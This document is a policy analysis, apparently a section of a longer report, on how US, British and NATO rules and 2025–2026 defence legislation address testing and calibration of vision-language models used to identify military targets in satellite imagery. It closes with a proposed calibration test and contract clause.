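Congress has been more specific about testing. PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies* reproduces the law, which gave the director until December 2024 to set minimum guidelines for evaluating models. The law suggests measures including continuous monitoring, conditions for retraining or retiring a model, and performance objectives that agencies can enforce in contracts with outside suppliers.

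The last of these is important for NGA, which plans to rely on models that others build. A supplier has little reason to improve a model's calibration if the contract rewards only accuracy. The director could make calibration a standard performance objective under the existing law.

The law also calls for guidelines on tracking what else is affected when an agency retrains or retires a model. For example, a weekly count of launchers might depend on that model.

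Congress added to these provisions in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. The most relevant addition appears in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, from ETO AGORA's public database of AI laws. It requires the intelligence community's chief AI officer to set testing standards, in proportion to risk, for common uses that include "machine translation, object detection, and object recognition".

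This wording describes tasks rather than types of software, so it covers a VLM that finds and names a vehicle. It doesn't mention judging activity, such as whether a unit is preparing to leave, although the list is not exhaustive. The standards must address performance, transparency and trustworthiness, among other qualities. An official could reasonably decide that a trustworthy model is one whose answers at 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time, but the act doesn't require that reading. It also sets no deadline for the standards.

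A companion provision, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025), requires the head of every intelligence agency to track and evaluate the performance of the AI the agency buys or builds. A calibration record would have to come from this tracking. For imagery, that means checking old identifications against better evidence when it arrives, such as a clear picture taken after camouflage netting is removed. An agency that records only how many images the software processed would learn nothing about the software's errors.

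### The Pentagon's assessment framework

The same act set up a parallel process for the Pentagon. According to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), a team under the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer must write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, and time periods for validating models. The team must also match the level of assessment to the risk of the final use.

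Matching assessment to risk would suit imagery work well, because the same VLM could pass for one use and fail for another. If it is used only to set the order in which an analyst opens images, a wrong answer wastes a minute or two and loose calibration is tolerable. If its answer goes into a target file, the agency needs to know how often the model is right when it reports 90% confidence.

The timetable is slow, however. The team has until June 2027 to finish the framework, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) contrasts this with the frequent release of new frontier models. Calibration can change from one release to the next, as it did between the June and July 2026 models in the portrait test by Kim and colleagues. An assessment completed in 2028 may describe a model that analysts no longer use, unless the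 team requires a new test for each version.

The definition of a major system leaves another gap because it excludes systems with few users. A major system must have at least 500 users a year, already be in operational use, and either be tied to a high-impact information system or be able to cause serious harm if compromised. NGA Maven, with more than 30,000 users, easily meets the 500-user requirement. A VLM that forty analysts use to identify missile launchers does not, however serious its mistakes might be. Basumallik and colleagues make a similar point about powerful systems with few users and suggest that Congress ask how the Pentagon will assess them.

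They also criticise the provision for leaving terms such as "governance structures" undefined, but accept that Congress had reason to keep technical thresholds out of the law. That reason applies to calibration too. If an act required a low expected calibration error, a model could meet the requirement by giving its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Congress could instead require the Pentagon to measure calibration and report the results, and let the testers choose the measure.

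Another part of the act requires a task force to promote isolated computing environments where staff with little technical skill can try out AI. An agency could use such an environment to test how its own analysts respond to a model's confidence figures.

### Directive 3000.09 and the Senate's draft

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive this for an urgent military need. Since the fiscal 2026 act, the Pentagon has had to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days.

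A VLM that helps an analyst write a report is not a weapon, so the directive doesn't apply to it. The directive could apply if the military built the model into a weapon system that finds targets and presents them to an operator. It requires such systems to have interfaces that trained operators can understand and that give them feedback on the system's status. "Status" more naturally means whether the system is switched on and working than how likely it is that a vehicle is a launcher, though one could argue that it includes a confidence figure.

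The order to rewrite the directive in 90 days alarmed some in Congress. A week after NSPM-11, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary about the risks that a rapid update could pose to American and allied forces. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit those risks if the revision shortened testing or reduced the role of human judgment.

Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee went further in June with its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act. The draft would write the directive's review process into law and specify criteria for testing. Systems would have to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and keep records of the data and logic used to select targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

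These provisions don't require calibrated confidence, but if the stored selection data included the model's score, they would produce much of the evidence needed to check whether that score is calibrated. The repository alone would be a poor basis for calibration because it would collect mistakes, and working out how often answers given with 90% confidence are right also requires a count of the correct ones.

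The draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that systems work in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. This is the right standard for decoys. But according to Liang, the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, so the office might have more to test and far fewer people to do it.

The House draft is less detailed. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and would require procedures for identifying the commanders or operators responsible for the use of force. In late October, *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (Price, 2026) reported that Congress was still considering safeguards for autonomous systems.

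### British and NATO rules

Britain's main rules for military AI are in Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), on dependable AI in defence. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development website, summarises JSP 936's standard as "appropriate human oversight". Related British policy refers to "meaningful human control", achieved through human involvement that suits the context. NATO's principles, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility.

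These formulas resemble the American one. They establish that a person must be in charge, but none specifies what that person needs to know about the machine's reliability. An officer who sees "missile launcher, 90%" and approves it has formally exercised oversight. That oversight is less meaningful if the officer didn't know that the model's answers given with 90% confidence were right only 74% of the time.

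NATO's principles also include reliability, under which members should test AI within well-defined uses throughout its life. This is close to what calibration needs, because a confidence figure is valid only for the kind of images on which someone has tested it. But the principle is general, so each member chooses its own tests. An ally could receive a British or American identification with a confidence figure and be unable to tell whether anyone had checked that figure.

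It might be simpler to extend the British and NATO rules on likelihood and confidence to machine output than to add a section on calibration to every AI policy. A sentence in PHIA's guidance could require any likelihood from a model to be based on a measured error rate.

### The January strategy

The Pentagon's AI strategy, which Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January 2026, five months before NSPM-11, puts much more weight on speed. Its goal is to have new models in use within 30 days of public release, and it lists testing and certification requirements among the "blockers" to remove. Basumallik and colleagues quote its statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

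Hegseth also told the Pentagon to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. That led to a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which refused to drop contractual limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Such a contract lets the military put a VLM to any lawful use without establishing whether the VLM is good enough for it.

The strategy does ask for one new kind of measurement, benchmarks for "model objectivity", to address ideological tuning that could distort a model's answers. These benchmarks would probably miss overconfidence, because a VLM with no political slant can still confuse cranes with launchers at 90% confidence. The Pentagon could broaden them to cover calibration, since a model whose confidence exceeds its accuracy isn't giving an objective account of the evidence.

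NSPM-11 is more balanced on paper, with assurance as one of its four pillars. It also orders agencies to speed up the purchase of the most advanced models within 120 days. The two aims are compatible if testing is quick. If it isn't, officials will have to choose between them, and the January strategy strongly suggests the Pentagon would choose faster purchasing.

### What delay and error could cost

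Former officials disagree about whether to wait for testing. Shelby Pierson, formerly of NGA, accepts that there is little doctrine on how to use confidence scores, but argues for fielding systems first and letting machines do the initial detection. Others, including Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who led Maven in its early years, warn against moving quickly without testing.

The case for fielding first is strongest when no analyst would otherwise look at the imagery. If one of those images shows a launcher, even an uncalibrated flag is an improvement. Field use also produces information that laboratory testing can't, and Maven's early detector improved quickly once it was in the field.

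Machine-first detection makes analysts less likely to find launchers the machine missed, because they start from its flags. They can't report misses they don't notice, so feedback from the field will consist mostly of false alarms. Developers who rely on this feedback could make the model flag fewer objects, causing it to miss more launchers while the reported error rate improves.

The argument against waiting also assumes that errors are cheap, which depends on the use. Suppose a VLM would help analysts find three launchers a week that they would otherwise miss, and would also lead to *r* false launcher reports a week. Fielding it now is worthwhile if

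$$\frac{\text{cost of a false report}}{\text{cost of a missed launcher}}<\frac{3}{r}$$

If *r* is 0.3, the agency should go ahead even if a false report is nine times as harmful as a missed launcher. If *r* is 6, it should go ahead only if a false report is less than half as harmful. The two sides could agree about the harm of each error and still disagree about the decision because they expect different values of *r*, which only testing can determine.

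The harm from an error also depends on how the output is used. A false report wastes a satellite pass if it prompts another look at the garrison, but it can kill the people around a fuel truck if it prompts a missile strike. Missing a launcher might do no harm in peacetime but lead to many deaths on the first day of a war. Pierson's approach therefore seems right for choosing which images to open, and Shanahan's warning for anything that enters a report or a target file without an independent check.

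An agency can sometimes field and test a model at the same time. It could run a new model on live images for a few weeks and keep its answers out of reports while analysts work as usual. Analysts would then check a sample of the images on which they and the model disagreed, and a smaller sample of those on which they agreed. This would show how the model performs on current images from the places that matter, but it would delay reports of any launcher that only the model found. To reduce this delay, the agency could send urgent flags to an analyst straight away and record them separately.

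### A calibration test within thirty days

A basic calibration test could fit within the Pentagon's 30-day target if the labelled images already exist. Suppose an agency keeps a secret set of 500 images of vehicles it has already identified, and a new VLM assigns 90% confidence to its answers on 200 of them. The measured share of correct answers among those 200 would have a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. Running the model takes hours, and software can score most of the answers.

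Building the test set is the slowest part of testing, since it has to include images of launchers under netting, cranes and decoys, taken in different seasons and with different sensors. This could take a year or more, but the agency has to do it only once for each kind of target and can then use the same set to test every new version of a model. Testing is most likely to delay a model when nobody has prepared for it.

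With such a set, an agency could write calibration into its contracts as a performance objective, as the law already allows. An invented clause might read:

> On the agency's sealed test set, between 85% and 95% of the identifications the model makes with 90% confidence shall be correct. The agency will report results separately for vehicles under netting and for decoys. The supplier shall submit every new version for the same test before release to analysts.

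With 200 answers given at 90 percent confidence, a model that is right 90 percent of the time would fail this test by chance less than one time in fifty. A model that is right only 80 percent of the time would pass about one time in twenty. The range would need to be wider for netted vehicles and decoys, because there would be fewer of them.

A supplier could try to avoid the clause by having the model never state 90%, so the agency would need similar ranges for other confidence levels and a minimum score for ranking right answers above wrong ones. It would also have to correct the results for the base rate in the field.

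NGA could include this kind of test in the pilot programme it began in 2024 to accredit AI models for geospatial intelligence. If accreditation recorded a model's calibration by type of target and image, NGA's software could attach that record to every machine-made identification, and the commander who received one could see how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy in similar cases. Accreditation could also be too slow. If it took 90 days and the Pentagon put models into use 30 days after release, analysts would work with an unaccredited VLM for two months, and the supplier might have replaced it by the time the result arrived.
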